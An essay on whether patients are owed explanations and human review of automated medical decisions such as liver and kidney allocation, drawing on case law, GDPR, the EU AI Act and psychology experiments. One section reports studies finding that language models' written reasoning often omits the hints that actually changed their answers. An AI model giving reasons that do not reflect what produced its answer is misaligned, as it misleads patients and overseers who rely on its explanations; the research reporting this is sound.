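Lazar thinks that when an official makes a justified decision without proper authority, the person it concerns often has no valid complaint, but everyone else does, because the official has taken a power that belonged to all of them. Susienka holds nearly the opposite, that the patient herself has the complaint even when the decision is correct.

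Lazar also considers London's point that people prefer a treatment that works to one they can explain. He agrees about treatments, because researchers can test them, patients can trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. He thinks these conditions are often missing when people use computers to exercise power. A transplant list falls between these two cases. Researchers can test predictions of death, and a patient's own doctor is on her side, but the allocation network has to serve patients whose interests conflict.

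### Child B

In *R v Cambridge Health Authority, ex parte B* (1995), English judges disagreed about how much a health authority had to explain. The patient was a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia whose doctors thought more intensive treatment would not be in her interests. Her father found a specialist willing to try further chemotherapy and a second bone marrow transplant, with a small chance of success, and asked the authority to pay about £75,000. It refused, citing the medical advice and its limited budget.

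In the High Court, Mr Justice Laws told the authority to reconsider. He said that where a child's life was at stake, it had to explain the priorities that had led it to refuse, and not merely "toll the bell of tight resources". The Court of Appeal overturned his ruling the same day. Sir Thomas Bingham said that a court could not judge how best to spend a limited budget. He thought it unrealistic to expect the authority to bring its accounts to court and show which other patient would go without if it treated this one.

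Bingham's objection is strong against a judge who wants to audit a budget in the middle of an emergency, but much weaker against a duty to publish priorities in advance. Under Daniels and Sabin's conditions, the authority would already have had to say publicly when it would pay for treatments with a small chance of success, and to offer the father an appeal that did not require a lawyer. The court also decided only whether the refusal was lawful, not what the authority morally owed the family.

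### A patient who wants to hear it herself

The woman with cirrhosis might accept the reasons the OPTN's committee gave the public and still object that nobody has explained anything to her personally.

Holders of this view can answer that the committee justified the rule to a public that includes her, and that its reasons apply to her as much as to the man who got the liver. She can insist that her hospital apply the rule correctly and can appeal if it does not suit her case. If officials bent the rule for the patients who reached them in person, as Seattle's committee did, they would have to answer to the patients who did not. Lazar adds that officials owe explanations to the people they decide about as well as to the public, and must be able to explain a particular decision when asked. He suggests that individual explanations matter more when the stakes for each person are high, as they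 are here.

Justifying the rule to the public is a good answer to a patient who wants special treatment, but an incomplete one for a patient who wants to understand the rule. Robinson found that the kidney rules were fully public, yet still could not make sense of them without talking to people who had worked on them. A sick woman with no training is unlikely to do better. If the point of publishing the rule is to let a competent citizen tell whether officials have treated her properly, somebody may have to go through it with her. That person would be completing the institution's duty and would not need to have made the decision.

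This view also depends on there being a public rule. When a surgeon turns down a liver because he thinks its quality is too poor for his patient, he uses his own judgment, which no committee has justified to anybody. The patient can then reasonably say that she is still waiting for an explanation.

Even where there is a rule, a patient may come too late to influence it. Grawe could object to the kidney proposal while it was still under consideration. If a liver patient finds an equally good objection to the existing liver rule, the committee may take years to act on it, and the change will benefit only patients who fall ill after her.

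## Whether people and machines state their real reasons

Most of the arguments so far assume that whoever explains a decision knows what produced it. If a surgeon turns down a liver and later makes up his reasons without realizing it, the woman with cirrhosis gains less than she might hope from hearing them from a human. Software may be unable to give her the explanation that Vredenburgh and others would let it deliver if its stated reasons also don't match what produced the decision.

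### Stockings, faces and moral opinions

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study, they showed 52 shoppers four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

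In another study, students read a scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change how moving they found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

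On this account, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is obvious and plausible. A surgeon who refuses a liver because it is badly scarred will probably give the right reason. If he refuses it partly because it is the fourth offer that night, he may not know that this influenced him.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and preferred the last pair, without knowing why it looked best. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but a patient who asks why she did not get a liver usually wants to know the causes.

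Swedish researchers later found a way to compare people's reasons for choices they had made with their reasons for choices they had not made. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps, a failure the researchers call "choice blindness".

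In a follow-up with 80 people, the researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones and found very few differences. One person explained a swapped choice by saying, "I like big eyes." An explanation can therefore sound natural and sincere even when it cannot be the reason for the original choice. The comparison does not show that the explanations of real choices were also invented. People also had only four seconds to choose between faces that meant nothing to them. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that other experiments have found choice blindness in a variety of domains.

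One of those domains is moral opinion, which is closer to the reasoning behind an allocation rule. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to support it. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed even among the most extreme ratings.

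### Doctors' stated criteria

A doctor has training and a medical record to draw on, so these experiments may exaggerate how often he would get his own reasons wrong. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) tested how accurately family doctors described their own reasons for prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. The doctors rated 130 imaginary patients who differed in 13 ways, including cholesterol level and other risk factors for heart disease. The researchers could then estimate how much each factor affected a doctor's decisions and compare this with what he said mattered.

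A transplant hospital could do the same with organ offers. If a surgeon says he refuses livers mainly because of the donor's age, a set of imaginary offers would show whether age changes his answer. A single refusal cannot show this, because nobody can repeat the offer with only the donor's age changed.

Doctors may also be unable to explain a good decision. *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* argues that an experienced doctor at the bedside notices more than he can put into words, and so may not be able to say exactly why he put a patient on a ventilator. If that is right, requiring a full explanation might lead him to give the reasons that are easiest to write down.

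### Twenty people choose who gets a kidney

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about allocating kidneys. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules, said which facts about patients should count, and then chose between pairs of patients. Each description gave the years of life the patient would gain, years on the waiting list, number of dependants, level of obesity, expected working hours and past serious crimes.

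Almost everyone mentioned age without prompting, and most thought working hours should not count. They disagreed about dependants, criminal records and past drinking or smoking. Even people who agreed that a fact mattered had different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how much a patient had suffered, and others thought whoever had waited longest should go first.

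In one pair, a patient with a dependant would gain 10 years and a patient with no dependants would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the patient with the dependant. One of them reasoned that 10 years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and "leaving a young adult". Another chose the same patient for having waited longer, while a third participant chose the patient with no dependants for the extra years of life.

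Researchers who model such choices often use a linear model, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the points. In such a model, a second dependant adds as many points as the first. But some participants cared only whether a patient had any dependants, and others counted dependants only if they were young. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum misses. Many said weighing up the facts best described what they did, but they could not give precise weights.

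As they talked, four participants also changed their minds about what mattered, including one who first dismissed working hours and then treated them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

These results are a problem for the proposal, described earlier, to predict what a rested and well-informed surgeon would choose. A linear model might often predict a person's choice correctly and still get the reason wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped to develop that proposal, also co-wrote the interview study. The study can't show how accurate the participants' own explanations were, because the researchers had to rely largely on what people told them. But it suggests that some people work out their reasons while explaining them, so an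 explanation that differs from their first thoughts may be better.

### What a formula can explain exactly

A rule-based score avoids much of this difficulty. The woman and the man who received the liver differed in only one input to the original MELD formula, creatinine, so creatinine accounts for the entire 6.63-point gap between their scores.

Even an exact formula can be hard to summarize. In MELD 3.0, when sodium falls by one unit, the score rises by 0.82 points if bilirubin is 1, but by only about 0.49 if it is 4. A hospital can truthfully tell a patient that low sodium raised her score, but the size of the increase depends on her bilirubin. The hospital can still give her the whole calculation, which fully explains the score but not why the committee chose the formula or why her surgeon refused an earlier offer.

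### Three models with the same explanation

Explaining an opaque machine-learning model usually requires a second tool. One common tool, SHAP, lists how much each input contributed to a prediction. In its simplest form, SHAP starts with a reference patient, changes one input at a time and averages the effect of each change over every possible order.

Suppose three models estimate a patient's risk of dying within 90 days based on whether she has kidney failure and whether she has an infection. The reference patient has neither.

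| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Kidney failure only | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Infection only | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Both conditions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Listed contribution of each condition for a patient with both | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

In model A, each condition adds 20 percentage points in either order. In model B, whichever condition comes first adds nothing and the other adds 40. In model C, whichever comes first adds 40 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each condition adds 20 points in all three models.

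A patient with both conditions would get the same prediction and the same explanation from all three models. But if her infection cleared up, her predicted risk would fall to 30 percent under model A and 10 percent under model B, and stay at 50 percent under model C. She could not tell from the list whether treating the infection would move her down a queue that puts the sickest first. Kim and Routledge's proposal to report the largest contributions would not help her, because both contributions are already on the list.

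Other tools build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, and the imitation can be wrong about a particular patient. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, say that such tools give experts a clue to follow up, and that most laypeople would struggle to understand the output. A clue could help an engineer find out why LiveR overrated hepatitis C, but a patient preparing an appeal needs something more reliable.

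### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models can write an explanation that any patient could read. Many now write a "chain of thought", a series of steps that comes before the answer. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download and run, and added hints, such as an answer the user appeared to favour. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models. Young cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) that found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

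A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers, the part a patient would probably see. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests used exam questions, not patients' files.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that some reasoning that fails the hint test passes other tests. This is plausible because any short explanation leaves things out, but the omitted factor may be the one a patient would object to. Suppose a note in the file says that another candidate's family has donated to the hospital, and this changes the ranking. An explanation that accurately describes everyone's blood tests but omits the donation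 would be inadequate.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also describes evidence that some models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning. It cites research in which training that rewarded only correct answers made the reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful. Training for better answers may therefore make explanations less reliable unless developers also train for faithfulness. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes training for faithfulness with a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

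Hospitals could run a similar test by removing the note about the donation, repeating the ranking many times and checking whether the order changed. This would show whether the note mattered even if the written reasons never mentioned it. Nobody can rerun the surgeon's decision this way. The test works only if someone suspects that the note matters.

### Whether having to give reasons improves decisions

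Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations have purposes besides accuracy. In law, they write, having to give reasons makes officials decide more slowly and carefully, partly because they worry about their reputations and what a reviewing court will say. A prediction algorithm has no reputation to protect, so asking it for an explanation does not make it more careful.

One paper finds that machine explanations are much better at increasing a decision-maker's authority, because a convincing explanation can win trust for a bad decision. It cites research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A transplant centre could therefore add explanations to its ranking software and get fewer complaints without improving any ranking.

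The argument needs some updating because newer models write out steps before answering, and these steps can affect the answer. Young cites experiments in which researchers shortened the steps or inserted mistakes, which changed the answers more on some tasks than on others. Asking for reasons first may therefore improve a model's answer, though not by making it afraid of criticism. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that the duty to explain could also make the people who build and buy the system more careful, but they expect the effect to be small.

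The claim about human decision-makers needs evidence too. Participants in the face experiments knew that they would have to explain some of their choices, and they still missed most of the swaps. But nothing important depended on their answers, and nobody would hold them to what they said. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people decide more carefully when others can blame them for a bad decision. If so, a surgeon should have to record his reasons before he refuses the liver, while doing so can still change his mind.

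### Holding someone to a reason that was not the cause

Suppose the surgeon tells the woman that he refused a liver because the donor was too old. He believes this, but he actually refused it because he was exhausted, and he would have accepted it if he had been rested. His explanation is false, but it commits him to a standard. She can ask why he accepted a liver from an older donor for another patient last month, and a colleague can tell him that age alone was a poor reason to refuse. If he keeps defending a bad reason, they can blame him for that as well.

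People can therefore be answerable for a decision without accurately knowing why they made it. This supports Susienka's case for a human decision-maker, which rests on someone taking responsibility, not on humans reporting the causes of their decisions better than machines do. But she also wants that person to have really considered the patient, and the experiment on moral opinions shows that people can sincerely defend a view they never chose. So the surgeon's sincerity when he talks to the woman is weak evidence that he thought about her case beforehand.

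For those who accept explanations from software, the importance of the evidence about unfaithful reasoning depends largely on what the explanation is for. Vredenburgh mainly wants the rule and the reasons for it, which a hospital can state accurately when it uses a published score. Rubel and his co-authors want the patient to understand what happened to her, and a false account does not help her do that, even if it comforts her. Justifiable AI does not claim to report the causes of a recommendation, so the evidence does little to weaken its case directly, though a person still has to adopt the reasons the software writes.

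Supporters of the best-decision view can fairly say that human explanations are a poor reason to prefer human decisions. But they can't treat a model's fluent reasons as evidence that it decides well, so they need to test its results.

The evidence fits best with the view that institutions must justify the rule. Members of the OPTN's committee may also be wrong about why they voted for a formula, but patients can read the formula and judge it whatever the members' motives were. There is no such text for a surgeon's refusals. To find out whether he refuses livers because they are older or because they arrive at night, the hospital would have to record every offer and compare them.

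## Whether a human reviewer meets the demand

Most laws and guidelines on automated decisions rely on a human reviewer, a person who can accept or overrule a machine's recommendation. How much this helps the woman with cirrhosis depends on what the reviewer can do. If a surgeon examines her case and could change the result, he has made a decision about her. If he can only pass the result on, he is relaying the machine's decision. If he must answer for a mistake he had no real chance of spotting, his main role is to take the blame.

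*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that political entities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to a human decision. They include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. The proposals take three forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a ban on machines making certain kinds of decision. Many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which a patient cannot enforce in court. According to the paper, the distinction between a human decision and an AI decision is also not always clear, and European judges have already had to rule on it.

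### When a score is the decision

Suppose the woman lives in an EU country that ranks liver patients by a computed score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects her. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with her explicit consent. Even when an exception applies, she must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

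The rules are stricter for health data, which any liver score uses. An automated decision based on such data requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects patients' rights. Consent is a poor basis for running a waiting list, because a patient who refused might lose her chance of a liver. An allocation network that let software decide would therefore probably need such a law.

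The network might reply that software never decides alone, since a surgeon has to accept the liver. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, made a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

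The court ruled that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to disclose its information about the score, and the bank would have to disclose information it did not have.

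Organ allocation can leave a patient in the same position. The network can tell the woman that surgeons make the decisions, and her surgeon can tell her that nobody offered him the liver. The surgeon who reviewed the offer was the man's, and he was considering whether the liver suited the man. No human considered whether the woman should have ranked ahead of him. Under the court's reasoning, her score probably counts as a decision about her, although a judge could distinguish a public waiting list from a private credit agency.

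The ruling does not depend on machine learning. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes any automated use of personal data to predict someone's health, so it could cover a published formula such as MELD. An intensive care triage score is less likely to count as a decision if a doctor at the bedside weighs it against everything else they know. If the lowest-scoring patients almost never get a bed, the hospital will find it harder to say that the doctor decides.

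Before this judgment, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) called Article 22 "an unenforceable second-class right" in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*. The court has since strengthened the right by ruling that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never objects.

### What the patient must be told

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets that phrase. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

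The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached. However complex the system was, the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

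A hospital that sent the woman with cirrhosis only the MELD formula would probably fail this test. It would do better to tell her that she scored 22 and would have scored 29 if her creatinine had been 3 instead of 1.5. The hospital also couldn't rely only on the arguments that Justifiable AI would write for a ranking, because it must describe what was "actually applied".

Her score explains only part of the result, because the liver went to a man with a higher score. His creatinine level is his own health data. Where an explanation would reveal protected information about someone else, the court requires the company to give that information to a regulator or judge, who weighs the two people's interests. The woman might therefore learn how the hospital calculated her score without learning why the man's was higher. A regulator could still check that both scores were right.

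She also has a general right to see her personal data and make sure it is correct, whoever made the decision. That right could help her catch a mistyped creatinine result even if a surgeon had ranked the patients by hand.

Neither judgment requires a human to write or deliver the explanation. The special right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a hospital that adds a human reviewer may take away the patient's right to have the software explained. *When is a decision automated*, a study of automated systems in migration and asylum, makes the related criticism that the legal categories do not fit the many systems that assist officials without replacing them.

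### The AI Act and the British changes

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these assisted decisions. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects someone. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*). The organization using the system, such as a hospital, would have to provide them even if a surgeon had signed off on the ranking.

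Article 86 requires an explanation but does not require a human to give it or to have made the decision. It covers systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists emergency patient triage but not organ allocation. The annex also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including health care, but ranking patients who are all eligible for a liver is arguably a different task. A fixed formula such as MELD may not count as an AI system under the Act.

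Douglas doubts that a right to an explanation can work for complex models, since post-hoc tools only approximate how those models reach their results. He would limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret. This limit would suit liver scores well enough, but it would not help with a model that only advises a doctor, which is the case Article 86 was meant to cover.

It is also unclear when the right begins. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Just before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that the technical standards and the bodies that certify products were not ready. The guide lists 11 changes, none of them to Article 86.

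The amended Article 113, which sets the start dates, does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has applied since August. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are delayed. A hospital could argue that its triage software will not legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that it has no duty to explain before then. A patient could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems on the list, and the list already exists.

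The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 by replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow most significant automated decisions if the organization informs people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Decisions based on health data remain under tighter limits, much like those in the EU, so the change would do little for a British hospital that wanted software to rank liver patients without a doctor.

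The British law also treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". A doctor who approved every ranking without reading it should not meet that test, but a court would need some way to distinguish him from a doctor who read every ranking and agreed.

| Law | Does it require a human? | Does it require an explanation? | Would it reach an organ or triage score? |
|---|---|---|---|
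| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, in the decision itself or, under an exception, on request | Not by itself, but Article 15 does | Probably, if the score largely settles the result |
| GDPR, Article 15 | No | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Same as Article 22 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, even if a human made the final decision | Emergency triage systems, yes; organ scores, unclear |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Usually, for decisions based on health data; otherwise on request | Yes, information about the decision | Probably, if no human is meaningfully involved |

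### How often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation

The law assumes that a reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. Experiments on diagnosis suggest that doctors often don't.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but still fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

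Explaining an AI's advice to a reviewer may not put the reviewer on guard against its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, they were still 9.1 points below their accuracy without AI, and the small difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

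Training people about AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85 percent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 percent. The trial was small and was reported in a preprint, before peer review.

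All three experiments used invented advice, and no real patient could suffer from a wrong answer. None involved choosing between patients. A surgeon deciding on a liver may be more careful, but may also be more tired and have less time.

Clinicians do overrule computers in other settings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), reviewing studies of electronic prescribing, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so the high rate does not show that clinicians reviewed each one carefully. A hospital therefore cannot show that its reviewers are thinking just by counting how often they disagree with the machine.

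It also matters how often reviewers overrule the system when it is right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of those mistakes but also overrules 4 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, or 38 of them. The hospital then makes 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had followed every recommendation. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to overrule wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate of correct ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the rate would have to be more than 99 times as high.

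Human review for accuracy therefore becomes harder to justify as the machine improves, unless the reviewer has information that the machine wasn't given. The woman's surgeon may know about her attacks of confusion, which aren't part of the MELD score. A second doctor who sees only the same blood tests has much less to add.

### Humans who absorb the blame

A reviewer who rarely catches mistakes can still be useful to the hospital as someone to blame for them. The legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that organizations may put humans into an automated process to take the blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the organization and the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

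One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

Suppose a ranking model underestimates how sick some women are, and a surgeon has ten minutes at night to approve its list. He approves it and a woman dies. Investigators ask why he didn't intervene. He had the formal power to overrule the model but no way of knowing that he should. The woman's family would have someone to blame, but if they accept that he is at fault, people might never ask why the hospital bought the model.

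Explanations can also shift blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that people may start to blame a system that appears to give reasons, which draws attention away from its designers. They also think people may wrongly blame those the system decides about, because an explanation makes them seem to have had some control. If a hospital told the woman that she would have ranked higher with a newer blood test, it would be easy to suggest that she should have asked for one, even if nobody had told her that the old test had expired. Lima and colleagues want regulation that keeps responsibility on the people who build such systems.

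This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a human decision-maker so that somebody is answerable. Susienka asks for a person who takes responsibility because he has understood and endorsed the decision. If the hospital assigns a reviewer responsibility without the means to exercise it, he does not meet her demand, and he may have grounds to complain about being held responsible.

### Whether the right has failed

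In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the aims behind the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He still wants people involved, but he thinks the law should stop focusing on the human "in the loop", who reviews each decision, and make more use of people before, after and above the loop.

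In organ allocation, people could choose the rule and test the model before it is used, as the OPTN's committees do now. Patients could appeal decisions afterward, and regulators could check whether the whole system treated some groups worse than others. These arrangements suit a national match run, where a reviewer for each patient would have only a few hours to compare her with everyone else on the list.

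The best reply to Adams-Prassl is that many reviewers have never had what they need to do the job. If a surgeon reviews a case badly with ten minutes and only a number to go on, that shows little about how well a surgeon would do with an hour and the patient's file. Four conditions seem necessary for a real review.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the decision, but a hospital can measure how long its surgeons spend on each recommendation. Surgeons who approve most recommendations within seconds are not reviewing them.

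He also needs information that lets him disagree for a good reason. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that being able to intervene is not enough to give a doctor meaningful control. Somebody involved must understand what the system can really do and recognize their own moral responsibility for it. The system must also respond to the reasons of the people concerned, including patients. If the woman tells her surgeon about her attacks of confusion and neither of them can get this considered, they have no control over the ranking, however well they understand the score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also warn that doctors who lose control of a system may struggle to justify their decisions to patients.

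A reviewer has authority when his disagreement can change what happens. A surgeon has this authority when he decides whether to accept a liver for his own patient, but not over the national ranking, where he can only ask the review board for an exception score. A hospital would mislead the woman if it presented him as the reviewer of her rank.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the model without being punished. A hospital might require a doctor to write a justification when he overrules the model but not when he agrees with it. Agreeing then takes less work and is safer for his career if the patient dies. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues list the wish for peers' approval as one of the pressures that make human decision-makers careful. In a department that trusts its software, the same wish could keep a doctor from objecting. Under a fairer rule, he would record his own view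 before seeing the recommendation and give reasons whether or not he agrees with it.

The AI Act adopts part of this list. Once the delayed duties apply, organizations using a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires designers to help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. But the trial in Pakistan suggests that people can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. A hospital could test its reviewers by putting wrong recommendations into simulated cases and counting how many they catch.

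Adams-Prassl could answer that few hospitals will pay for all this, and that a right which works only under ideal conditions gives poor protection. That answer is strong where thousands of patients wait on one list. It is weaker where a surgeon declines a liver for a patient he knows, because he already has most of those conditions, including her file and the power to decide. A hospital that let software make the decision and gave him a minute to approve it would be taking those conditions away.

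## What patients and the public say they want

People's answers about human review depend heavily on whether they judge a machine on its own or compare it with a human. Supporters of human review often assume that patients want it, but researchers have asked transplant patients less often than members of the public.

### The British liver survey

In 2022, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two hundred people finished the survey, and 172 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

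Of these respondents, 69.2 percent found using AI in liver allocation at least slightly acceptable, compared with 84.3 percent for AI in medicine generally. Most (72.7 percent) disagreed that they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated livers, while 10.5 percent agreed and the rest were neutral.

Most respondents expected AI to be more consistent (89 percent) and less biased (82 percent) than humans. But 73.3 percent thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6 percent agreed that it would dehumanize health care. Of these concerns, fear of dehumanization best predicted whether someone would find AI allocation unacceptable. Expecting AI to be consistent made no clear difference to whether they found it acceptable.

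The researchers then asked people to divide 100 points among five qualities in a decision-maker. Accuracy got the most points, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. The low score for interpretability is a problem for anyone who bases a right to an explanation on what people want, though someone can care most about an accurate ranking and still want to know how the hospital arrived at it.

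People were divided over how to build such a system. About 41 percent preferred AI that learns from past human decisions, 35 percent preferred AI with objectives that people had chosen, and the rest had no preference. People agreed more about which factors should count. Half were told that a committee would choose the recipients and half that AI would, but both groups wanted much the same things considered, including urgency, the chance of survival and past drinking.

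In the survey, 87.2 percent agreed that a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI, so the results do not show that people want machines to decide alone. The researchers did not offer a human alternative, because earlier studies had found that people usually prefer humans when they can choose. Respondents who found the AI acceptable may therefore still prefer a surgeon.

### When people compare machines with humans

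In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) compared how people rate decisions made by humans and by AI. They gave 478 North American adults two or three short stories each, in which either a healthcare professional or an "AI healthcare app" made a decision about the reader. Some stories were about diagnosis. In others, the reader needed a kidney or a ventilator and either got it or did not. The table shows the average ratings for the kidney and ventilator stories.

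| | Human gives it | AI gives it | Human refuses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with dignity and respect (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Dehumanized (1–5, higher is worse) | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Trust in the decision-maker (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 2.70 |
| Appropriate decision-maker (1–7) | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.61 | 3.66 |

People found the AI more dehumanizing, less trustworthy and less appropriate than a human decision-maker, whether or not they got the treatment. But the outcome affected their sense of dignity and respect more than the decision-maker did. They rated humans slightly higher on dignity and respect, but the differences could have been due to chance.

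In the diagnosis stories, participants did feel significantly more respected by a human. Their feelings about respect were roughly the opposite of what Tasioulas's view would suggest, since he thought people had more reason to want a human for moral choices than for diagnosis.

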